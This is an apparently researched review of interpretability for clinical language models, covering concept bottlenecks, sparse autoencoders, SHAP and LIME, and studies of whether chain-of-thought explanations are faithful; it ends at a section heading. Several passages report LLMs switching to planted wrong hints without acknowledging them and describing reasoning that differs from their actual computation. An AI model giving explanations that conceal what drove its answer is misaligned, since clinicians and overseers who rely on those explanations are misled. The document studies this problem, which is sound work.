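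Hospitals assign standard ICD-10 codes to patients' diagnoses for billing and statistics. In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) tried to predict the 50 most common codes from discharge summaries, using 113,918 hospital admissions. They chose 160 concepts, such as "fever", "insulin" and "smoking". To label the training data for the concept scores, they used a rule that searches for each term and ignores it after words such as "no" or "denies". A rule much like those for lexicons therefore defined each concept.

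Sved and Lu compared the models by F1 score (1 is perfect), averaged over the 50 codes. A strict concept bottleneck scored 0.164, the best black box scored 0.711, and their new design, ShifaMind, scored 0.712.

The strict version's large drop in performance probably isn't typical. The 160 concepts include "gout" and "copd" (a chronic lung disease), which are nearly identical to two of the codes, so a working bottleneck should have predicted at least those two easily. Sved and Lu suggest that the narrow layer of concept scores limits both what the model can represent and how well it learns during training. They also ran each model only once. The opposite result for depression makes sense because the PHQ-8 total is the sum of eight symptom scores, so concept scores for those symptoms contain most of the information needed to predict it. How much performance a bottleneck loses therefore depends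 heavily on whether the developers can name the concepts that determine the answer.

ShifaMind avoids the loss by passing more information through the bottleneck. For each concept, it gathers related information from the summary into a row of 768 numbers. It averages the 160 rows into one, strengthens or weakens each number according to the whole text, and predicts the codes from the result. A separate part of the model produces the readable concept scores. The model does not use these scores to predict the codes, so if a clinician changed the score for "fever" from 0.9 to 0, the predicted codes would stay the same.

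The name "concept bottleneck" is therefore misleading here, at least as most people would understand it. Sved and Lu offer some evidence that the concepts matter. When they hid the words for the concepts most closely related to a diagnosis, its predicted probability fell by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.020 for the patient's other diagnoses. But a black box's predicted probability of diabetes would probably fall in a similar way if someone deleted every mention of insulin from a diabetic patient's summary. Sved and Lu acknowledge that they have not shown that each internal concept matches its name, and they have not tested the scores with clinicians.

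### Finding features inside a language model

All the methods so far require a person or an LLM to decide in advance what to measure. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for features already present in a language model's internal numbers. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that each of these numbers tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one reveals little.

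The autoencoder is a small neural network with two halves. The encoder converts the language model's row of numbers, x, into a longer row of features, z, of which only a few may differ from zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from those few features:

rebuilt x = z₁ × d₁ + z₂ × d₂ + … + a constant

Each d is a row of numbers belonging to one feature. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the squared difference between x and its rebuilt version. Any one text is about only a few things, so a feature that is allowed to be active only rarely often ends up representing a single recognisable idea.

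The features come without names. An LLM names each one by comparing texts in which the feature is strongly active with texts in which it is not, and describing the difference. For news headlines, Peng and colleagues report features such as "Protests or actions of dissent" and "Climate change or global warming". In speeches from the US Congress, one feature responds to criticism of Congress for doing nothing.

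These features have been disappointing for detecting concepts that researchers can already name. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is happy, in which classifiers using the features did no better than classifiers using the model's original numbers. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, asking an LLM whether a text contained the concept worked better than using the features. These results are expected because the rebuilt version can only lose information. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method lower priority after such results.

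Peng and colleagues argue that the method is still valuable for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. To learn which headlines attract readers, Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on headline embeddings, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had an LLM describe them. People rated the resulting hypotheses as more helpful than those from other methods, and more of the hypotheses were statistically significant. Once a concept has a description, researchers can label the headlines for it directly and test it without the autoencoder, which limits the harm from an unreliable feature. Peng and colleagues propose similar searches for symptoms in medical records that predict how patients fare, and for improper cues in existing models. Such a search might have drawn attention to Ellie's questions sooner.

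*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) applies the idea to economics experiments in which participants answer open-ended questions. A ready-made autoencoder marks about 10,000 features as present or absent in each answer. Carlson then tests whether each feature is more common among people who received some information than among those who did not. If no feature differed between the groups, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about 500 false discoveries, so Carlson uses stricter tests that limit the chance of getting more than a chosen number of them. Only the features that pass are given descriptions. Carlson writes new ones because the ready-made descriptions are usually poor on new kinds of text, and then tests how well they fit on answers set aside for this purpose.

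A more serious objection is that the features may depend on chance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from Guide Labs, a developer of interpretable models, raises this objection. It cites work by Korznikov and co-workers in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different sets of features. In some tests, random versions did as well as fully trained ones. Carlson is more favourable, citing evidence that features recur to some degree across models.

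Both can be true if some features are stable and others are not. A social scientist who confirms every discovery on new data can tolerate this instability. It is a much bigger problem for explaining a decision about one patient, because a second autoencoder, trained equally well, could produce a different explanation of the same decision.

### Building the concepts in from the start

Madsen and colleagues' alternative is to train a language model with named concepts from the beginning. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Just before it produces a word, it splits its internal numbers into a part made of known concepts, a part made of unknown concepts and a remainder. Because the last step is linear, the score for each possible output word splits in the same way:

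word's score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

If the known concepts contribute 3.0, the unknown ones 1.5 and the remainder 0.5, the word's score is exactly 5.0. Each known concept's share of the 3.0 is also exact. Unlike an autoencoder's features, these concepts are part of the calculation that produces the model's output, so a person can change that output by turning a concept down.

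The model needed a list of concepts far longer than experts could write. An LLM tagged nearly 44 million passages, and software grouped 14 million different tags into clusters. An LLM then named the clusters and merged near-duplicates. The resulting names, plus some labels for tone and other properties, came to 33,732. Another model then assigned them to passages throughout the training text. About 8% of the concepts are medical.

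Madsen and colleagues ran a small test of the concepts and their names with human annotators. Nine annotators looked at the words most typical of 100 concepts without seeing the names. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the words. The LLM's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. An LLM therefore seems able to name a cluster at least as well as a person, but a good name doesn't help much when the cluster makes no sense.

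Madsen and colleagues measured how the concept layer affects performance by training smaller models with and without it, over a roughly 1,000-fold range of computing. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This is encouraging for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the strongest current models are much more capable than any in this comparison.

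Steerling-8B is still far from fully readable. It has many more unknown concepts than known ones, and the unknown ones have no names. Madsen and colleagues report that the share of the output passing through concepts rises with scale, but their measure counts known and unknown concepts together, so a high value does not mean that named concepts account for most of the output. How the model detects concepts in a text also remains hidden in the network, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. The split into concepts also explains only one word at a time. If the model wrote that a patient should be referred, the concepts behind the word "referred" would not necessarily explain why it recommended the referral.

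### What stays opaque in each method

The table compares the accuracy of each readable method with that of a black box on the same task. The tasks differ between methods, so the figures cannot be used to rank the readable methods against one another.

| Method | What a person can read | What stays opaque | Result against a black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon (LIWC) | The word list, every counted word and the weights | Nothing in the calculation | 67.8% against 89.5% on film reviews |
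| SenteCon without fine-tuning | Category names, scores and weights | Why a sentence gets its score | 86.5% against 89.5% on film reviews |
| SenteCon with fine-tuning | The same, but the names fit worse than LIWC's | Why a sentence gets its score, and what the score now measures | 93.4% for both on film reviews |
| Thousands of yes/no questions | The questions and answers, if there are few enough to read | How the software predicts answers from an embedding | 77.6 against 85.9 on sentence similarity |
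| 23 rated questions and a regression | The questions, ratings and weights | How the LLM arrives at each rating | Average error of 2.91 points against 3.51 on the PHQ-8 |
| Strict concept bottleneck | Concept scores and weights | How the network computes the concept scores | F1 of 0.164 against 0.711 on diagnosis codes |
| ShifaMind | Concept scores that the diagnosis does not use | The 768 numbers that produce the diagnosis | F1 of 0.712 against 0.711 on diagnosis codes |
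| Sparse autoencoder | Descriptions written by an LLM, and example texts | How the language model computes the features, and whether another training run would find them | No improvement on 113 detection tasks |
| Steerling-8B | The exact contribution of each named concept to each output word | Unknown concepts, the remainder and how the model detects concepts | Within about 10% of similar-sized models on average |

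## Does a model's explanation show why it gave its answer?

An explanation usually shows only part of why a black box gave its answer, and a reader cannot tell from the explanation what is missing. Software can mark the words that most affected the output, or an LLM can write out its reasons. The marking follows a defined calculation but does not show how the words work together. Written reasons are easier to follow, but an LLM can produce convincing ones that had nothing to do with its answer. In two 2026 studies of written medical explanations, removing a finding the model had cited seldom changed its answer. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it may seem, because a model can use a finding and still reach the same answer without it.

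### Dividing the credit among words

Suppose a tool estimates the probability that the writer of a message is depressed, and the message contains the words "not hopeless". To find out what each word contributes, software can blank out one or both words and run the tool again. Here are some invented results:

| Words the tool sees | Estimated probability of depression |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
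| "not" | 30% |
| "hopeless" | 80% |
| "not hopeless" | 20% |

Adding "hopeless" raises the estimate by 50 points when "not" is missing, but lowers it by 10 points when "not" is already there. A word's Shapley value is the average of such changes over every order in which the words could be added. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Two words have only two possible orders, so the values are:

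"not" = (0 − 60) / 2 = −30

"hopeless" = (50 − 10) / 2 = +20

Together they make −10, which is exactly the difference between the estimate with neither word and the estimate with both. For a text of M words, the general formula is:

value of word i = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words other than word i, where |S| is the number of words in S and f(S) is the model's output when given only those words. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible word orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

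*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this into a general method called SHAP. It proved that Shapley values are the only way to give each word one number such that the numbers add up to the model's output, absent words get zero, and a word's number never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. Calculating the values exactly is rarely practical, since a message of 30 words has more than a billion subsets. The paper's approximation, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with one weight per word. Subsets that keep nearly all the words or nearly none count most in the fit.

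LIME, a slightly older method, also fits a weighted sum. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random words from the text, record the model's output for each version, and give more weight to the versions closest to the original. They limit the sum to a few words so that people can read it. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb, so its numbers may not add up to the model's output.

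Both methods can show that a model relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Even an imperfect explanation can show that such a classifier will fail elsewhere.

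A list of word weights can mislead a clinician about a single patient. A clinician who saw +20 beside "hopeless" would conclude that the word made the writer seem more depressed, but in this message it made the writer seem less so. According to the list, the estimate for "hopeless" alone should be 50% (30 + 20), but the tool gives 80%. This illustrates Rudin's argument that a simple imitation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model behaves in a complicated way even for texts very similar to the one being explained. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing users the result.

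Clinical notes make the problem worse. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) reports that LIME often highlights trivial words in long discharge summaries, and that scoring single words misses phrases such as "admit for observation". Because LIME deletes words at random, its list of important words can also change from one run to the next. SHAP and LIME also often disagree. On medical abstracts, *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) found an average overlap of 0.31 between their lists, where 1 means identical. Two ten-word lists with that overlap would share four or five words.

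Even with a perfect list, a clinician would have to read the passage to learn whether the patient was calling their football team or their own life hopeless.

### Asking the model for its reasons

An LLM can write an explanation of its answer in whole sentences. The step-by-step reasoning it writes before or alongside the answer is called its chain of thought. The model generates each new word from all the words before it, so reasoning written before the answer can affect it. But the question alone may have already determined the answer, with the reasoning merely fitted to it, and the text can look the same in either case.

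Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tried to distinguish faithful explanations from merely plausible ones without looking inside the models. They gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, the collection of medical exam questions that Bedi and colleagues also used. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

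In the main test, each model answered a question and listed up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with a marker for missing text, then asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed, which happened for only about one step in ten. The test removes the evidence for a step from the question, although it is often described as removing the step itself.

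In another test, the researchers added a line to the question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models usually chose that option, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Steps whose redaction changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Chose the wrong option named in a hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
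| Mentioned using the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Medical accuracy, rated by physicians (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Trustworthiness, rated by lay people (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The hint never appeared in GPT-5's or Gemini's explanations. It appeared in about half of Claude's, but Claude followed the hint 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned it. These mentions would have helped a reader spot the problem, but they did not improve the answers.

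Afolabi and colleagues also argue that removing cited evidence helped more often than it hurt, which suggests that the evidence had not been driving the answers. Redactions corrected a wrong answer in 14% to 31% of attempts and made a right answer wrong in only 5% to 11%. The conclusion does not follow from these rates, because each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct. Over all the questions, redactions lowered accuracy by 2 points for GPT-5, 5 for Gemini and 8 for Claude, according to the detailed results (the main text gives 1 point for Claude, which doesn't fit the other figures). A model's wrong answers are also likely to be its lowest-confidence ones, so almost any change to the question could change them.

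The ratings in the last two rows of the table come from a separate exercise. Five physicians and ten lay people read the models' replies to 30 questions that patients had posted on the AskDocs forum, without knowing which model had written each one. The physicians gave GPT-5's replies an average completeness score of 4.19, compared with 2.98 for Gemini's, and considered GPT-5's the least likely to cause harm. The lay readers trusted all three models' replies about equally and found Gemini's the easiest to understand.

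The GPT-5 replies that physicians rated as more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand (a correlation of −0.37). Lay people's trust rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings for Gemini (0.47), but barely for Claude (0.12) or GPT-5 (0.03). These correlations are rough because they are based on 30 questions. They suggest that a patient's trust is a poor guide to medical accuracy, but they don't measure faithfulness, because neither physicians nor patients can tell from a reply how the model produced it.

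### Removing the concepts a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on more models. They asked six LLMs 150 MedQA questions and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The models included GPT-4o-mini, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and two medical models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts.

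Bolla and colleagues found that the figure was lower when the model had answered correctly (0.212) than when it had answered incorrectly (0.398). For MiniMax-M2.5, it was 0.09 for correct answers and 0.41 for incorrect ones. They call this a correctness paradox, and suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical reasons.

A worked example shows how hard this test is to carry out. The question describes a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini named five concepts, among them "cardiac anomalies" and "DiGeorge syndrome", a genetic disorder. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, so the researchers counted the defect as causal. They also counted DiGeorge syndrome as causal, but the printed case never mentions it. The model inferred the disorder from the findings, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

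An answer can also change when the question stays the same. Bolla and colleagues asked each unaltered question ten times, with a setting that lets answers vary. MedGemma gave its usual answer in 96% of runs, but OpenBioLLM did so in only 73%. Removing a concept changed OpenBioLLM's answer in 28% of tests, which is close to the 27% of runs in which its answer varied without any removal. If the removal tests used the same setting, they may have measured little except this model's ordinary inconsistency. MedGemma's answer changed in 23% of removal tests but varied in only 4% of runs without a removal, so the removals probably caused most of its changes.

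The researchers also warn against taking agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but had only 8.8% of their cited concepts in common. However, when a single model was asked the same question repeatedly, its concepts overlapped by only about 3% to 13% between runs, so the models overlapped with each other about as much as with themselves. Each list of concepts may be one selection from many possible reasons, or the lists may give the same reason in different words.

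### When two findings are each enough

A model can score low in a deletion test even if it used the reasons it gave. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a minimal example of this. A system answers "yes" if A or B is present, and both are. Deleting either one leaves the other, so the answer stays "yes". A deletion test would count both as unused, although deleting both changes the answer.

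Doctors often have more than one good reason for a diagnosis. For example, a doctor may diagnose a heart attack from a typical heart tracing and a blood test that shows damage to the heart muscle. Hiding either result might not change the diagnosis, but that would be a poor reason to think the doctor had invented the explanation.

The same argument could explain the gap between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a model gives each diagnosis points and chooses the one with the most. Five findings each add 2 points to diagnosis X, for a total of 10, and the runner-up has 5. Deleting any one finding leaves X with 8 points, so the answer never changes and the test scores the explanation at 0 out of 5. If the runner-up has 9 points, deleting any one finding changes the answer, and the explanation scores 5 out of 5. The model used the five findings in the same way both times, so the scores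 differ only because its lead was different.

Models are more likely to be right when the evidence clearly favours one answer, and deleting a single concept matters least in those cases. Correct answers should therefore score lower on deletion tests of faithfulness, even if every explanation is equally faithful. In Bolla and colleagues' results, which fit this prediction, removing a concept changed MiniMax's answer 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38.2% of the time on hard ones. They interpret this as a sign that the model uses shortcuts on easy questions, which would also produce the difference.

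Direct evidence shows that a model can use a finding even if removing it doesn't change the answer. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) measured both which diagnosis a model ranked first and how far that diagnosis led the alternatives. In one case, removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, cut that diagnosis's lead by 9.50 for a Qwen model but left it in first place. For BioMistral, the same removal cut the lead by 6.13 and changed the diagnosis. Checking only the final answer would have missed the larger effect.

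The same thing happens with single words. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a triage model gave a 98.7% probability that a patient with stroke symptoms needed immediate care. Deleting any single word lowered that probability by less than one percentage point, and the words with the largest effects included filler. Shapley methods, which remove words in many combinations, ranked the three main signs of stroke first. SHAP therefore handles redundancy better than testing written reasons one at a time, despite its trouble with "not hopeless".

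Afolabi and colleagues' questions did contain redundant information. Their printed example concerns a baby boy with "recurrent bacterial infections". They redacted that phrase, but this removed almost no information because the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times for his bacterial infections.

Redundancy could explain much of both low figures, but nobody has measured how much. The models may also have recognised a familiar type of question and ignored most of the findings they later cited, as Bolla and colleagues believe. Deleting one item at a time cannot distinguish these possibilities. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation by calling their result a lower bound, and Bolla and colleagues do so by recommending that several concepts be removed at once. Both teams' figures can also be too high, because models sometimes change their answers at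 random or react to the gap left in the text.

A better test would remove all the cited findings together and compare the effect with removing the same amount of uncited clinical detail. If the model had used its stated reasons, removing the cited findings should change the answer much more often. The researchers could also record how the probability of each answer shifts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the opposite approach, called sufficiency, which keeps only the cited words and checks whether the model still favours its original answer. In the example with A and B, either one alone would pass. But a model may respond strangely to a case of only a dozen words, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

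### What a hint test can and cannot establish

Hint tests avoid the problem of redundancy. If a model answers A, then switches to B when someone adds a line recommending B, the added line caused the switch. An explanation of B that cites only clinical findings leaves out a decisive cause.

The test has to count only cases where the hint changed the answer, though. Some models would have chosen the hinted option anyway, and some ignore the hint. *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, adds a wrong hint, and counts only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Its questions are also open-ended, so a model is unlikely to guess that answer by chance. Afolabi and colleagues calculated their 51% for Claude from all 100 questions with a wrong hint, including the 20 or so where Claude did not follow the hint.

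The results also depend on how researchers decide whether an explanation acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to a hinted wrong answer, and judged the same explanations in three ways. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of LLMs to judge the cases that the search had not flagged raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the explanation gave the hint as a reason for the answer rather than mentioning it in passing, counted 69.7% as acknowledgements.

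The difference was much larger for hints that presented the answer as somebody's opinion, at 97.3% with the search and the panel and 53.9% with Claude. The ranking of the models also depended on the method, and Qwen3.5-27B came first by one and seventh by another. Young concludes that researchers should not compare percentages from studies that judge explanations differently.

The zeros in Afolabi and colleagues' results may be undercounts. Every pattern in their phrase search contains a form of the word "hint", so the search would have missed an explanation that attributed the answer to "the option you suggested". They checked a sample by hand and found no errors, but they too regard their rates as minimums.

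A hint test also examines only one influence on the answer, the hint that the researchers inserted. A model's explanations could mention every hint it used and still be wrong about why it gave a clinical answer.

### The dispute over chain of thought

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer without further checks. They set out four criteria. The steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must really depend on them, and the account must include every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. The reasoning should also be sound, but they relax this requirement because a faithful account of a model that reasons badly would contain bad reasoning.

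A model's explanation can omit or misstate how it reached its answer. In older tests, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 saw examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. They then often chose the option in that position, but never mentioned this pattern in their reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues repeated the test on three newer models and found almost no effect. Another model miscalculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the correction. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

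Barez and colleagues think such gaps are likely because an LLM performs many calculations in parallel, while its text can describe only one step at a time. They also note that if a model can reach an answer by several routes, deleting one written step may have no effect, and they count such a step as failing their first criterion. But a step that describes one of several working routes is accurate but partial, so "incomplete" seems fairer than "unfaithful".

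Researchers in medicine often overlook that a model's written reasoning may not show why it gave its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, with extra checks by hand for high-stakes fields. In 21.7% of all papers, and in 14 of the 35 medical ones, the method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning being faithful.

The most direct reply, which concerns hints, is Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a response to an earlier version of the paper. They argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, since any short account leaves things out. They first reproduced the usual result on three small open models, where at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then examined those explanations in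 other ways.

Researchers first replaced the models' reasoning with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%, so the reasoning had affected some answers. They then had the models explain the same answer many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in nearly 90% of cases, while the other two did so in fewer than 50%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting, extra attempts hardly increased how often the models mentioned it.

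One experiment tested whether a hint affects a model's answer directly or through the reasoning the model writes. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint and attached it to the original question without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. This showed that the hint had influenced the answer through the reasoning.

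This is good evidence that written reasoning can influence a model's answer, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to rely on that reasoning. If a wrong suggestion leads a model to select the findings that support it, the resulting text will have influenced the answer without showing where the answer came from. A clinician also normally sees one explanation, not the best of 16. The study also has a technical weakness, because the LLM that checked for mentions of the hint found only 31% of them, and 64% of the mentions it reported were false alarms. However, Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

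*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) supports the view that a model's explanation can reflect how it reached its answer, using evidence from inside a model. It identified features that were active both when the model wrote its reasoning and when it gave its answer. Switching these features off made the answer less likely. Keeping only these features largely restored the answer, but keeping random sets of the same size did not.

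The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using it for communication and for monitoring models. They differ mainly on how much an omission matters. In medicine, that depends on what the model left out. Few people would object if an explanation skipped a routine blood count, but omitting the referring doctor's guess or the patient's race would be more serious.

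None of this work uses material that closely resembles a hospital record. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the available tests in October and found faithfulness the least well covered of six aspects of clinical reasoning. They identified only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removed evidence to see whether the answer changed. Bolla and colleagues' study would be a second, but it also uses exam questions. Jiang and colleagues found no such test for free-text answers based on records that build up over time, in which a new result may overturn an old diagnosis. Those records often repeat the same fact in several notes, so redundancy would be an even greater obstacle.

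### What a clinician may infer from a written rationale

Suppose an LLM advises that a patient's chest pain is probably due to anxiety, and cites the patient's age, a normal heart tracing and a history of panic attacks. The clinician can check each of these against the record and decide whether together they justify the advice. If the tracing was in fact abnormal, the clinician should reconsider the advice, whether or not the model used it. The rationale is useful here as an argument about the patient, as a colleague's note would be.

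The clinician cannot conclude that these three findings produced the advice, or that nothing else did. The referral letter may have contained the words "probably anxiety", which would influence the answer much as the hints did in the experiments. The patient's race or tone might also have affected it. McCalla and colleagues' models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients, yet their explanations could have cited the symptoms in each case without mentioning race.

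If the clinician suspects that the referring doctor's letter influenced the advice, the best check is to delete the doctor's opinion from it and ask the model again a few times. If the advice consistently changes, the opinion mattered, whether or not the rationale mentioned it. If the advice stays the same, the opinion may still have played a part, because the other findings may be enough to produce the same advice without it. But the clinician then knows that the advice doesn't depend on the opinion, which is probably more useful for this patient than knowing whether it played a part.

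## Do explanations help clinicians and patients decide better?

Clinicians clearly prefer some explanations to others, but there is much less evidence that explanations help them make correct decisions. In experiments that included wrong AI advice, explanations rarely helped people reject it and sometimes made them more likely to follow it. Explanations can still raise average accuracy by leading people to follow an AI that is usually right.

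Studies of explanations measure whether people like them, trust the tool more because of them, or make more correct decisions. An explanation can increase liking and trust without improving decisions. A psychiatrist might find an explanation clear, trust the tool because of it, and then refer a healthy person. To test whether decisions improve, researchers need cases with known answers, including some that the tool gets wrong.

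### What clinicians and patients prefer

In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how clear clinicians found different explanations of the same tool. The tool estimates whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations or delusions. The researchers used 943 transcripts of a standard interview with 581 people aged 12 to 30. Software divides each transcript into 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness, and an LLM summarizes each part. A smaller language model then labels each summary "high risk" or "healthy", and the more common label becomes the result for the transcript. The tool was right for about 91% of the transcripts kept out of training, compared with about 84% for always answering "high risk".

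The researchers used SHAP to measure each word's influence and presented the results in seven formats. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated each format from 1 to 5 for interpretability.

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with the influential words coloured | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom areas | 3.71 |
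| The most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Chart of symptom areas with one narrative | 4.32 |
| Narratives about several symptoms | 4.21 |

The experts clearly preferred sentences to isolated words. The chart with a narrative came first, but this may have been chance, because the four formats with sentences did not differ significantly from one another.

The narratives are also questionable as explanations. Another LLM, Qwen3-4B, produced them by rewriting the influential passages as a description of the symptom and adding a quotation from the interview. In an automatic check, 6.76% of the statements contradicted their source. Even an accurate narrative describes the patient rather than the classifier, which may have responded to something else in the same passage. Clinicians may therefore have rated the narratives highly only because they prefer reading about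 a patient to reading about a model.

Fong and colleagues did not test whether any format led to better decisions. Such a test would have to include healthy people whom the tool wrongly flags. One version of the classifier flagged about 19% of the healthy transcripts. The software selects the sentences that count most towards "high risk", so even when a healthy person is flagged, a clinician would see the strongest evidence of illness in the transcript.

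*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* had 63 surgeons and physicians make decisions about ordering blood before surgery, first without AI advice and then with it. It compared three kinds of explanation by acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. None of these measures shows whether the decisions were correct. A doctor who accepts wrong advice raises the acceptance score as much as one who accepts good advice.

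In interviews, clinicians ask more for help using AI output than for technical detail. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their usual work, while the AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. The need for an explanation also depends on the task. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse thought that assigning a bed required less explanation than diagnosing a pneumonia that resembles chronic lung disease. A senior nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations most.

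Patients may prefer a different kind of explanation from doctors. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for images. In an experiment with 118 people, most without medical expertise, counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and another method on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

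The EU's highest court suggested the same kind of explanation for automated credit decisions, so such explanations may suit patients who want to contest a result. But Afolabi and colleagues' comparison of lay and physician ratings suggested that satisfaction and trust are weak evidence that patients can judge the advice.

### Explanations that revealed the error

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, measured how often clinicians made correct decisions. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six cases came with an AI's prediction. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 participants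 to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used, so the study provides evidence about imaging.

Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from an ordinary model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above their unaided baseline with ordinary predictions and explanations, and 11.3 points below it with biased predictions. Adding explanations to the biased predictions still left accuracy about nine points below the baseline, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

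The explanations contained the information clinicians needed to reject the biased predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that responded to low bone density in patients over 80, although bone density is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The highlighting showed this but did little to help. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, researchers had noticed the asthma rule because it was written in words and obviously absurd. A highlighted area on an X-ray is harder to interpret, and a clinician with a patient to diagnose may not stop to ask why the model used that area. A sentence saying the model had relied on bone density might have worked better, but this experiment did not test one.

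### Why an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing

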